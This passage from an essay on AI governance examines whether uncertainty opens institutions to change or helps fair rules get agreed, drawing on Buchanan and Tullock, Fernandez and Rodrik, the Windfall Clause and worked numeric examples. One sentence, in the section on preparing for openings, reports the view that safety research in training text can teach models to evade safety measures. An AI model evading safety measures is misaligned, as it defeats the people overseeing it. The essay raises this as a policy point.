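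Other measures cannot simply fill in the missing years either, because they give different results. Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2025), in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, found that text-based measures surged in 2025, while measures from financial markets were elevated but not extreme and surveys showed little recent increase. They concluded that uncertainty was above its long-term level but below its peaks in the financial crisis and the pandemic. Although these measures mainly track economic uncertainty, their differences are a reason for caution about any index built from newspapers, especially one built from a single newspaper in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

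The index does not measure leverage either. Newspapers might express the same amount of doubt in both of the equally uncertain worlds from the previous section, although reform mattered in only one. A high reading could mean that a parliament is about to make a decisive choice, or that everyone is waiting for the result of a distant battle. The index may be a good way to find periods worth studying, but researchers still have to show that different decisions would have led to different institutions.

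### People who lived through a juncture

Surveys can get closer to what ordinary people believed. The 2024 review by Callen and colleagues uses a quarterly NATO poll of about 11,500 Afghans. It asked whether the national army would be able to defeat its opponents, in effect the Taliban, in the next few years. The outcome would largely decide whether Afghans lived under an elected government or a theocracy. In September 2008, 39 percent expected the army to win, 23 percent expected it to lose and 34 percent were unsure. Belief in a government victory rose by about 8 percentage points after a request for more American troops leaked, and fell by almost as much after news of a withdrawal. So people were following events and had good reason to think that decisions in Washington mattered.

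The review compares these beliefs with where people took their disputes. On average, 21 percent said they had used a state court rather than a local council. Use of the courts was higher where more people expected the Taliban to lose, but this link was weaker where people disagreed more. The review measures disagreement by the standard deviation of answers on a five-point scale, roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. In its main estimate, an extra ten percentage points of confidence that the Taliban would lose went with about 0.7 points more use of state courts where the standard deviation was 0.5, but only about 0.2 points more where it was 1.

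One explanation is that a court ruling is of little use unless your neighbours will respect it. Even people who expect the state to win may avoid its courts if they think others expect it to lose. Uncertainty may therefore make it harder for a new institution to take hold, even if it helped to remove the old one. This counts against the premise that what an opening produces will last. The evidence is tentative, because the effect of disagreement is marginally significant and loses significance when the estimate allows for a separate time trend in each district. The findings are also correlations, and a weak court may cause both disagreement and low use.

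Field experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. The review found 64 articles in fifteen leading journals that reported experiments on institutions in places where the basic rules were plausibly changing. In rural Liberia, police patrols that held town meetings and talked with residents made people feel safer and more willing to report crimes, especially minorities without access to customary alternatives. In Medellín, the city sent liaison staff into neighbourhoods to settle disputes and connect residents with the state. This improved the state's perceived legitimacy in neighbourhoods where the state was already relatively strong.

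These experiments show that fairly modest deliberate changes can affect how people see and use institutions in unsettled places. The argument about uncertainty also depends on whether the same changes would have achieved less in settled places, which the review can't show because it left out experiments in stable political systems.

### Does AI qualify?

Callen and colleagues cite rapid advances in AI, climate change, weakening democratic safeguards and the shifting global balance of power as current examples of how institutions can be unsettled. By their definition, though, a technology alone is not enough, because people must also be unsure about the rules that allocate and limit power.

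Afghans in 2008 knew the two possible systems of government quite well, since they had lived under both, but did not know which would prevail. With AI it can easily be the other way round. A Danish voter may have no idea what AI will be able to do in 2035 and yet be almost certain that an elected parliament will still be making Denmark's laws. Of the unknowns about AI's trajectory, speed and the ceiling concern the technology, while control comes closest to uncertainty about institutions.

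There is some evidence of such uncertainty among experts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was far from sure whether governments would restrict AI releases, or whether large democracies would stay democratic if AI advanced quickly. The second question is about the rules of power in the strictest sense. But these forecasts come from a selected panel, and Callen and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody was systematically collecting the public's beliefs about future institutions on a large scale.

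The rules on AI itself seem unsettled, but there is not yet evidence that AI has opened constitutions, or the balance between parliaments and governments, to change. The review counts only the fundamental rules of politics as institutions. Most AI laws would fall outside that definition, so the review's findings apply to them only by analogy.

Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, are more confident. They say that AI will certainly present a critical juncture if it keeps improving at its recent pace, and that the result will depend on the institutions each country already has. They start from the Black Death and argue that AI could drive countries further apart than earlier shocks did, because it affects many industries in different ways, it changes faster than law does, and access to it is very unequal. The United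 States and China hold more than 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are not online.

Their most interesting reason is that governments disagree about what AI is, whereas in 2020 few disputed that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. The United Arab Emirates sees AI as a way to industrialise and has appointed a minister for it. The United Kingdom worries about large-scale harm and has built a testing institute. Others expect mainly disruption to jobs. Each government builds institutions to match its beliefs. Deep uncertainty can therefore produce a lot of institutional change without making any country's citizens feel that their future is open.

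Nagar and Eaves expect countries to diverge more if AI advances quickly and remains concentrated, and less if it advances slowly and spreads. Slow progress would give governments time to copy what works elsewhere. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with scenarios and don't test it. If existing institutions largely determine how a country responds to a shock, people waiting for a shock to make institutional change possible may miss much of their chance to influence the response, because it depends on what the country builds beforehand.

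### Change without an opening

Some political scientists doubt that most institutional change happens in unsettled times. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that institutions can be transformed gradually, without a breakdown. In what they call layering, reformers leave an old rule in place and add new ones beside it, which may eventually matter more. In drift, a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances do. For example, a minimum wage fixed in dollars loses value as prices rise, even if legislators never vote to cut it.

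Hogan writes that most crises lead to continuity or incremental change. He also points out that researchers have used the idea of a critical juncture loosely. One well-known study treats a 23-year period in Peru as a single critical juncture, but it looks to him like incremental change. He had earlier proposed that a change should count as a critical juncture only if it is significant, swift and enduring. That standard is sensible for explaining large reforms, but it would exclude the near misses that Callen and colleagues want to keep.

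AI law already contains something close to drift. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. The platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because a specific law covered only the copyright complaints. Legislators had written a law for one kind of complaint and not the other, and when the technology changed, copyright holders ended up with more protection than the victims of fake images, which legislators had not intended.

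The European Union's revised liability directive is closer to layering. It covers software under an existing system of product liability, so courts can apply familiar ideas about defects and damage to a new kind of product. Such changes don't depend on a moment when sweeping change seems possible, and they can add up. Ten amendments that each improve the expected outcome by 3 points do as much good, on average, as a 60-point reform with an even chance of passing.

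The same institution can change both gradually and through sudden openings, so evidence of gradual change does not refute the case for openings. But it does weaken the inference that choices made in a turbulent period have unusually large effects. Over twenty years, routine updates to copyright, liability and procurement rules might shape AI more than one dramatic law. Drift may also change the effects of existing institutions while a legislature waits for the uncertainty to clear.

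### Who gets to use an opening

Even if institutions do open to change, the changes could make things worse. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects the greatest danger after human-level AI is in wide use but before systems far beyond human ability arrive. By then everybody will be paying attention to AI, and governments will be willing to consider drastic measures they would now dismiss, some prudent and some disastrous.

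Leicht worries that AI will also have damaged the politics that produces good decisions. Large numbers of office workers could lose their jobs at about the same time, which might lead to a crackdown on the technology or to welfare promises that no government could keep. Countries without access to the best systems might fear falling permanently behind, and some might attack before a rival grew stronger. Officials who already struggle to follow the technology would have even less time to understand it. A warning that would get attention today might be lost among many others.

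The argument applies only if some time passes between the two stages. Leicht expects the gap to last years and sets aside the possibility of a very rapid takeoff. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 is right, the gap could be too short for much lawmaking. Leicht's prediction about politics is also a conjecture, though a reasonable one, and it is at least a good reply to anyone who treats an opening as valuable in itself.

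Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, agrees in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that large changes often come in bursts. He notes that the United States created NASA and the research agency DARPA and passed the National Defense Education Act within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed the Patriot Act and later created the Department of Homeland Security. A cyberattack, a child safety scandal or a sudden Chinese advance might prompt similar changes in AI policy. Nobody can know which will happen, or who will be in office, so Watney wants people to draft and check proposals now. Otherwise, he warns, legislators will fall back on whatever is available, including rules the industry has written for itself.

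A reformer's reason to welcome an opening for change depends heavily on who has prepared for it. Suppose that an opening guarantees some new AI law, and that a good law would improve the expected outcome by 30 points while a bad one would worsen it by 30. If legislators are equally likely to choose either, the opening leaves the expected outcome unchanged. If preparation raises the chance of a good law to 70 percent, the opening improves the expected outcome by 12 points (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30). If the only finished draft comes from a company that wants protection from competitors, and the chance of a good law falls to 30 percent, the opening worsens the expected outcome by 12 points.

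Leicht and Watney disagree about how much anyone can usefully prepare. Leicht thinks most proposals written today for superhuman AI will fail to address what matters, because nobody knows enough about the systems, the risks or the government that will have to deal with them. Watney himself gives an example that supports Leicht's view. He reports that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers favoured including their own research in models' training text so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now the opposite, because that research can teach models to evade safety measures, so a law requiring its inclusion would have done harm.

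That is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against preparation in general. Leicht also wants governments to improve their ability to understand AI, and Watney emphasizes public capacity. He estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests AI systems, could carry out its part of the government's AI plan for about $84 million a year. He also proposes an independent body to investigate AI accidents and a reserve of engineers who could quickly enter public service. Watney was recruiting for a team that supports this kind of work, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But expert staff can replace a proposal when it becomes outdated.

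Public capacity also needs political support to survive. Watney warns that if an idea becomes identified with one party, the other may make opposing it part of its identity, and the next administration may dismantle what the last one built. He therefore wants coalitions that cross party lines. Such coalitions are hard to build when every group knows exactly what it would lose under a new rule.

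## Why not knowing who will gain can make fair rules easier to agree

People who can't tell whether a rule will help or hurt them have less reason to fight over it, and may prefer one that treats both winners and losers tolerably. Uncertainty about who will gain could therefore make fair institutions easier to adopt. If it raises a campaign's chance of success from one in four to one in two, the campaign's expected effect doubles, even if the reform does the same amount of good once it is in force.

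### The veil of uncertainty

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which separates the choice of rules from the decisions people later make under them. A voter deciding whether her town should build a particular road usually knows whether she would drive on it. But when she is deciding how many residents must agree before the town builds any road, she doesn't know which roads will be proposed over the next thirty years or whether she will favor them.

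In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the voter weighs two losses when choosing a voting rule. The first is the harm from decisions that others take against her interests. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because she can then block any decision. The second is the burden of reaching a decision, which rises steeply near unanimity because every member can hold out for better terms. Suppose she expects to lose 40 from bad decisions and 10 from bargaining under a simple majority, 20 and 15 under a three-quarters majority, and 0 and 90 under unanimity. She will choose the three-quarters majority because its total of 35 is the lowest.

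Her neighbours can make much the same calculation, since they don't know their future roles either. Each expects to win some votes and lose others, so a rule that favours a particular group has little appeal, even to someone with no generosity towards the others. They are behind a veil of uncertainty, which means they are choosing a lasting rule without knowing how it will affect their own position.

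Buchanan and Tullock also set out the conditions under which a self-interested person would support a biased rule. She would have to foresee which issues will arise and how they would turn out under each rule, be confident that her gains on some issues would outweigh her losses on all the others, and get everyone else to agree. The last condition is important because they assumed that people choose a constitution unanimously. An ordinary legislature can pass an AI law by majority vote, so a majority that sees an advantage in a biased law can enact it without anyone else's agreement.

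In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan argued that the uncertainty arises because rules are general and permanent. A dairy farmer will almost certainly oppose a cut in the support price for milk. He might support a general ban on political interference in prices, because he would lose the milk subsidy but pay less for other things, and he can't easily tell whether he would gain overall. Brennan and Buchanan thought people in this position mostly try to avoid disaster. For example, almost nobody would accept a rule that let one randomly chosen citizen decide who goes to prison, even though everyone would have the same chance of being that citizen.

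The philosopher John Rawls had a similar, better-known idea, the veil of ignorance. It is a thought experiment about what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their class, talents or wealth. Liberty Matters (2013) points out that Rawls and Buchanan both derive the authority of rules from the fact that people would choose them under fair conditions. But Buchanan relies on uncertainty that people really have. His standard example, according to Econlib, is the law on liability for accidents. Most people know a good deal about themselves, but not whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one.

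A billionaire can accept Rawls's argument and still vote against a tax on billionaires. Behind Buchanan's veil, he would have a selfish reason to vote for the tax if he might really become poor. This makes Buchanan's version more useful for predicting what people will agree to, but less useful for judging whether the result is just. How well it predicts agreement is unsettled. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a discussion of Brennan and Buchanan's book, accepts that uncertainty makes more agreement possible but leaves open whether it is enough to produce unanimity.

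Liability rules are harder to agree on for AI than for car accidents. Nearly every driver is also sometimes a pedestrian, while an AI developer can be fairly sure it will be a defendant much more often than a victim. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is closer to Buchanan's driver, because it might sue its supplier one year and face a patient's lawsuit the next.

### Splitting a prize before anyone wins it

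For the veil to produce a fair and lasting deal, people must really not know their own prospects, the rule must last long enough for that ignorance to matter, and the promise must still bind people once they learn their prospects. A simple contest shows how much depends on the first and third conditions.

Suppose two parties compete for a prize of 100 and the winner takes everything. Each values a sum of money at its square root, so 100 is worth 10 to them and 50 about 7.07. The first 50 matters much more to them than the second, which makes them averse to risk.

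At even odds, the contest is worth 5 to each party, half the 10 that winning is worth. An equal split is worth 7.07 to each, so both prefer it. Either would accept as little as a guaranteed 25, because the square root of 25 is 5.

Now suppose the odds are 80 to 20. The contest is worth 8 to the favourite, who therefore refuses an equal split but accepts 64 or more. It is worth 2 to the other party, who accepts 4 or more. They can still make a deal, but only one that gives the favourite between 64 and 96.

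Once the winner is known, they have no reason to accept less than 100, because the loser has nothing to offer in return.

A favourite with a chance p of winning needs at least 100p², and the other party needs at least 100(1 − p)². That leaves 200p(1 − p) to bargain over.

| Odds | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
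| 70–30 | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 80–20 | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 95–5 | 90.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |
| 100–0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The side more likely to win stops accepting an equal split when its chance of winning passes about 71 percent, but agreement on unequal terms remains possible well past that point. Reformers who wait until one side is clearly ahead may therefore still get a treaty or a law, but they are unlikely to get equal terms.

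The result depends on the parties being averse to risk. If they valued every unit of money equally, a contest at even odds would be worth as much to them as an equal split, and they would gain from a deal only if the contest wasted something. A company whose founders care mainly about being first might prefer the gamble.

Agreement also depends on the parties having roughly compatible views of the odds. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance, each demands 64, for a total of 128. Neither party knows who will win, but they still can't agree. So deep uncertainty about AI could prevent a bargain that the parties could reach if their views of the odds were compatible.

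Broken promises can also leave an honest party worse off than having no agreement. Suppose the parties are equally likely to win and agree to an equal split, but only one of them would keep its word after winning. That party gets 50 if it wins and nothing if it loses, which is worth about 3.54 to it, less than the 5 it would get from the open contest. An honest party should sign only if it thinks there is at least a 41 percent chance that its rival would keep its word too.

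### Creating ignorance on purpose

When people know too much about their own interests, a constitution can sometimes make them less certain. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) examines how the United States Constitution does this. An everyday example is an official who regulates the stock market and has to put her investments in a blind trust, so that she doesn't know which shares she owns and can't favour them.

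The Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws works in a similar way. Legislators who punish past thefts can check whether they or their friends have stolen anything, but they know much less about who will break a law in the future. The Constitution also bans laws that punish named people, so legislators have to write general rules, which might apply to their allies.

Delaying when a rule takes effect can also make it harder to know who will gain. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A member who may lose her seat doesn't know whether she is voting for her own pay rise or her rival's. Vermeule also cites a senator who told Congress in 1886 that it was a good time to pass a law on counting electoral votes. A new administration had just begun, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision".

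Brennan and Buchanan rely heavily on permanence, but Vermeule is doubtful because people often care more and know more about the next few years than about the distant future. Suppose a biased rule would certainly bring a company 10 a year for three years, and after that would be equally likely to bring it a gain or a loss of 10 each year. The company still expects to gain 30, so the long uncertain period hardly affects its choice. Delaying the rule by three years would remove the certain gain.

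The Constitutional Convention of 1787 lends this doubt some support. George Mason told the wealthy delegates that their descendants would be spread through every class within a few years, so they should protect the poor out of self-interest. Gouverneur Morris asked who could say which state his children would live in. Vermeule reports that these veil arguments were largely inadequate. Delegates from large and small states often pursued their states' immediate interests and settled major questions by frank bargaining.

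Later decision-makers can also get around a lasting rule. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to the facts of that case, so the majority had less reason to fear that the precedent would one day help the other side. Politicians gain very little from restraint today if they expect their opponents to reinterpret any precedent they set.

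Deliberate ignorance also has drawbacks. Vermeule notes that officials who know less about who will gain may make worse decisions, and that officials who can't benefit from acting may do less. A three-year delay would be an especially harmful way to make AI legislation impartial if the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

### Constitutions written by parties that might lose

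The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied how countries choose institutions when they leave authoritarian rule. According to Wikisum's summary of his argument, the choice depends on whether the parties know their relative strength. If they know that one side is stronger, the rules favour it. If they know that the sides are evenly matched, they may fight a civil war or adopt democracy as a temporary arrangement. If nobody knows the balance of power, they tend to adopt many checks and balances, which is the most stable outcome.

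The middle case shows why we shouldn't rely too much on the prize example. Even odds are not enough, because two equally strong parties may each know exactly which constitution would suit them. They must also be unsure which rules would favour them.

Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applies a similar idea to courts. A party that expects to stay in power has little use for judges who can overrule it. But for a party that might soon be in opposition, a strong constitutional court is a kind of insurance, since the judges will protect it when it loses. Ginsburg compared Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea. In Taiwan, one party dominated the transition, and the court started out with less power. In South Korea, several leaders with a real chance of winning the presidency shaped the 1987 constitution, which created a new constitutional court. Roh Tae-woo won the election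 that December with about 37 percent of the vote, and his two main rivals each got more than a quarter.

The veil of uncertainty could explain this pattern, but so could something simpler. When several parties are about equally strong, each can block a constitution that favours another, whether or not they know who will win the next election. In these cases, equally strong parties are usually also unsure who will win, so a handful of countries isn't enough to tell whether uncertainty or equal strength produced the courts.

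### An experiment with an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) varied what people knew and kept everything else the same in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields, some of which had many more trees than others. The other three members were computer players, although in most of the studies participants believed they were playing with people.

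An AI assistant could either collect as many trees as possible for the group, by working in the richest fields, or help the worst-off members. Each participant chose which principle the assistant would follow for the whole group. Some already knew which field they had, and the others chose before finding out. Participants were promised a larger bonus, up to £1.50, for a larger harvest.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high among participants who did not know their field. In two much larger studies, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect also appeared in the fourth study, in which participants knew that the other players were bots. In the fifth, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant difference between the groups. Gabriel and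 McKee (2023) wrote in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for DeepMind's website, that the preference for helping the worst-off appeared in all five studies. They did not mention the lack of a significant difference between the groups in the fifth.

The researchers then tested whether people would stick to their choice by giving each participant a new field and asking which principle he or she would choose for another round. In the second study, among people whom the principle of helping the worst-off had helped the first time but would not help now, 66 percent of those who had originally chosen in ignorance stayed with it, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. For the principle of collecting the most trees, the corresponding figures were 29 percent and 33 percent. In the fourth and fifth studies, choosing in ignorance did not make people significantly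 more likely to stick to their principle.

This gives some hope that agreements made in ignorance will last, but it is weak evidence about whether people keep promises. The second round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to the principle. They had also not made a deal with anyone, and no opponent was trying to talk them out of the principle.

The experiment suggests that the prize example leaves out people's concern for fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5 percent. Participants explained their choices after the harvest, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Still, if not knowing who will gain prompts people to think about fairness as well as to insure themselves, they may accept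 somewhat more equal terms than the square-root calculation predicts. It is hard to say whether this would carry over from a £1.50 bonus to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Does AI put everyone behind a veil?

Some people argue that AI is now creating Rawls's veil of ignorance in real life, because the more change you expect, the less you can infer about your future position from your present one. A well-paid American programmer who expects AI to remake the economy should therefore imagine that she could end up almost anywhere in it, perhaps near the world's median income of about $3,500 a year. The extreme case is the singularity, a hypothetical point beyond which technological change becomes impossible to predict. She would then know nothing about her future place, so she would have a selfish reason to want a society in which a randomly chosen person lives well.

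People who make this argument accept that it is weaker if the rich expect to get richer, but say AI will probably change the value of skills, houses and shares so much that many wealthy people can't feel safe. They add that some people in Silicon Valley already worry about being left behind permanently.

But AI can make people's futures less predictable without making every position equally likely. Suppose that without AI, a shareholder expects an income between 90 and 110, and a garment worker between 2 and 4. With AI, the shareholder might get anything from 10 to 1,000 and the worker anything from 1 to 20. Both face far more uncertainty, but the shareholder still has little reason to plan for the worker's life. Treating every position as equally likely would be the careless use of indifference that Greaves warned about, and the concentration of computing power in two countries is evidence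 that the chances are unequal.

Wealthy people can also protect themselves privately, which people without savings can't do. A wealthy person who fears that AI will destroy her salary can buy shares in AI companies, and she then needs public insurance less.

### Promising to share a windfall

The best-known attempt to use the veil for AI is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Allan Dafoe and others connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant share of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. An example is annual profits above 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1 trillion.

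An early promise is appealing because its expected cost is low. Suppose a company pledges half of its profits above $1 trillion, so that a year with $3 trillion in profits would cost it $1 trillion. If the company has a 1 percent chance of such a windfall, the pledge's expected cost is $10 billion. If the company pulls ahead and its chance rises to 30 percent, the expected cost rises to $300 billion. The clause also has several of the features that Vermeule describes. It applies to future profits, can cover every company on the same terms, and takes effect only after a long and uncertain delay.

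But the veil does not explain why the companies would share with everybody. In the prize example, a party with no chance of winning would accept a deal without being given anything, and it has nothing to offer the others. Two leading companies with even odds would gain by insuring each other, and could do so without giving anything to a farmer in Malawi. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged much the same limit. They wrote that members of a dominant group who know their position would never, on purely economic grounds, choose rules that give the less fortunate an equal part in government. They thought this mattered less where people can move between groups, because coalitions there tend not to last. If AI makes ownership more important than work, moving between groups could become harder.

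So a company needs a reason other than mutual insurance to adopt a windfall clause that benefits the whole world. Its founders might be generous, its employees might insist on the clause, or it might want to head off a tax. None of these reasons depends on not knowing who will win.

OpenAI had made a similar commitment before the proposal appeared. In 2019, it capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their money and promised anything above the caps to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now a foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring.

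The foundation may do better under this arrangement than under the cap if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but it will probably receive a smaller share of an enormous windfall, which is what the cap was meant for. The timing matters most for the veil argument, because OpenAI dropped the cap before any windfall arrived, once large profits had become more plausible and the company needed a great deal of capital. This is only one case, and OpenAI had written the commitment itself, so other parties had less power to enforce it than they would have had with a contract or a law.

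A transfer of shares is safer than a promise of future profits. If two companies that were equally likely to win each gave half of its stock to the other today, the loser would already own half of the winner and wouldn't have to rely on its generosity. A public fund that held shares in every leading developer would protect citizens in a similar way, although governments could divert the fund's money and companies could dilute its stake. States competing for military superiority have no comparable shares to exchange.

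Uncertainty about who will gain is probably greatest among ordinary workers. A junior lawyer and an accountant may both know that they will never own much of an AI company, but neither can tell whose job will survive. Each therefore has a reason to support insurance for people whose wages collapse. Unlike the farmer in Malawi, they can vote for the legislature that would have to create it. Such a law would bind employers and taxpayers without relying on the winners' goodwill, at least until a later majority repealed it.

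That makes AI unemployment insurance a better candidate for early agreement than a global share in company profits. But the same voters may oppose a reform that puts their current jobs at risk. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed that a majority may reject a change that would benefit most voters, because they can't tell in advance who will gain.

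## Why not knowing who will gain can block reform

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives the example of an economy with two sectors. Of every 100 people, 40 work in the sector that a reform would help and 60 in the sector it would hurt. After the reform, 20 of those 60 move to the first sector and gain too. In total, 60 people gain 0.2 each and 40 lose 0.2 each, for a net gain of 4. If everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

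But the 60 people in the losing sector know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each therefore has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of 0.067. All 60 vote no and the reform fails. This can happen even if nobody is irrational or afraid of risk, and even if everybody knows that most people would have been glad of the reform afterwards.

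The same ignorance can also lead people to pass a reform that most of them come to regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, only 10 people start in the favoured sector. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes, but 70 of the 100 end up worse off.

In a single vote, then, uncertainty could favor either reform or the status quo. When people can vote again, it creates what Fernandez and Rodrik call a status quo bias, a tendency to keep existing arrangements even when a change would make people better off overall. People learn whether they have gained or lost only if a reform passes. In the second example, the 70 losers can then repeal the reform, even though it added about 4.3 to the group's total. In the first example, the reform fails, so the 60 voters still expect to lose 0.067 the next year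 and vote no again.

The prospect of repeal can also change the first vote. Someone who has to pay for training before she can switch sectors may find the training worthwhile if the reform is permanent, but not if she expects the next parliament to reverse it. She then votes against a reform she would have supported if it were guaranteed to last.

Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. Authoritarian governments opened Taiwan and South Korea to trade in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, all against the wishes of business. Business later became the policy's strongest defender in these countries. That fits the theory but isn't strong evidence for it, because companies that free trade had ruined were no longer there to object, and the governments could ignore or silence the losers.

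The winners could promise to compensate the losers, but they might not keep the promise. In the first example, each of the 60 winners could pay 0.133, which would cover the losses of the other 40 and leave each winner 0.067 ahead. But after the reform the winners are a majority, and they can vote to stop paying. A worker in the losing sector would expect to gain 0.022 if the promise held and to lose 0.067 if it did not, so she should vote for the reform only if she thinks the promise has more than a 75 percent chance of holding.

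### Harmful reforms and reforms that stick

Ciccone's 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, found that the formal trade model in Fernandez and Rodrik's paper differs from this example. In the model, workers have to pay part of the cost of changing sectors before they learn how hard the change will be for them. Because they can't recover that money, some of them then switch and want the reform to stay, even though they might well have opposed it if they had known the full cost in advance. Uncertainty can therefore produce a permanent reform that informed voters would have rejected, so the model does not yield the bias that Fernandez and Rodrik claimed.

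Ciccone built a model in which uncertainty sometimes blocks a reform that informed voters would have kept, but never leads voters to adopt one that informed voters would have rejected. Workers in the model can change sectors at no cost, and they discover how good they are at the new work by doing it for a while.

Whether a reform survives its second vote therefore depends partly on what people do between the votes. A clerk who has spent two years training as a nurse under a new law has a reason to defend it, even if she would have voted against it at the start. She has much more at stake than a clerk who has only waited for benefit payments. Reformers who expect opposition in the second vote have a reason to get people to adapt early, though this would protect bad laws as well as good ones.

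Ciccone also points out that uncertainty blocks some reforms that would do more harm than good. Suppose 51 people would gain 0.1 each and 49 would lose 0.5 each. If they all know their positions, the 51 vote the reform through, and the group loses 19.4 in total. If nobody knows who will gain, everyone expects to lose 0.194 and the reform gets no votes.

The reform in Fernandez and Rodrik's first example would also have passed if none of the 100 people had known which sector they would start in, because each would have expected to gain 0.04 and voted yes. It fails because 40 people know they will win while the other 60 don't know whether they will. This is one difference from the veil of uncertainty, under which nobody knows whether they will gain.

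### Voters who fear losing the next vote

A reform can fail even when no later vote could reverse it. *Political Risk Aversion* (Valderrama, 2009) describes a firm that its employees own and run by majority vote. They vote first on which technology to use and then on how to share the income.

This example uses invented numbers that fit her assumptions. In a firm of 100 employees, 40 produce 10 each and the other 60 produce nothing. The productive employees could earn 6 elsewhere, so the majority can take up to 4 from each of them before they leave, which gives each of the 60 about 2.67. Then a new technology becomes available. It would keep the 40 productive and give each of the others a 25 percent chance of becoming productive too, raising the firm's income from 400 to about 550.

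But about 55 employees would then be productive, and they would use their new majority to stop sharing. Each of the 60 would have a 25 percent chance of earning 10 and would otherwise get nothing. Their expected income would be 2.5, less than the 2.67 they get now, so they vote against the technology. If they had known which 15 of them would succeed, those 15 would have joined the 40 in voting for it, giving it a majority.

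Valderrama calls the employees politically risk averse because they mind losing their influence over the next decision, not risk as such. Distributional uncertainty therefore blocks the change, but aggregate uncertainty about whether the technology works at all would not. If the technology would make either all 60 productive or none of them, they would stay in the majority either way and vote for it.

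Valderrama's employees may also respond by changing the institution. Outside investors could buy the firm, introduce the new technology and pay the productive employees only the 6 they could earn elsewhere. The investors would make a profit of 220, so if they compete for the firm, they will offer about 2.2 per employee in advance. An unproductive employee would then get 2.2 for certain and a 25 percent chance of a wage of 6, worth 3.7 in all, so she votes to sell. The productive employees would also gain, getting 8.2 instead of 6.

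An advance payment could play a similar role in politics, although nobody can legally buy a legislature in this way. People who fear that AI will weaken their bargaining power might give up a veto over its use in return for shares in a public fund, which they would keep even if they lost their majority. But the payment has to be large enough. In Valderrama's model, employees refuse to sell when the new technology is only slightly better than the old one.

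### When doing nothing is also a gamble

Whether uncertainty about who will gain helps or blocks agreement depends on what happens if people don't agree. Under the veil of uncertainty argument, people who don't know who will gain find it easier to agree. That fits the parties who split a prize in advance, because they otherwise faced a contest they might lose. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters, however, can reject the reform and keep exactly what they have.

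The vote changes if doing nothing is no longer safe. If doing nothing carries an expected loss of 0.1 for the same 60 people, they vote for the reform, because its expected loss is only 0.067. They vote this way even though they still don't know which of them will gain and still expect to end up worse off than they are today.

AI can change people's lives even when the law stays the same. Companies can introduce new systems without a vote, so an old employment law may protect people less and less, a process Streeck and Thelen described as drift. Voters who treat the present as their safe option may therefore be comparing the reform with conditions that will no longer exist.

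Suppose a country has strict rules on dismissal, which protect the 60 percent of its workers who have office jobs. The government proposes to relax the rules and, in exchange, pay for retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost income when someone who has lost a job takes one with lower pay. If the effects are the same as in Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, a third of the office workers would move to better jobs and the rest would be worse off.

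If AI progress stalls, the old rules keep protecting office jobs, and office workers have good reason to vote no. If AI can soon do most office work, the rules may be worth little, because employers can stop hiring or go out of business. Office workers might then face an expected loss of 0.1 without the reform, and they should vote yes. They should also vote yes if they think the chance of rapid progress is above two thirds (the expected loss of 0.067 under the reform, divided by 0.1). This assumes that the reform would treat them equally well in both cases, which favors the reform, since retraining is worth less if AI can do the new job too.

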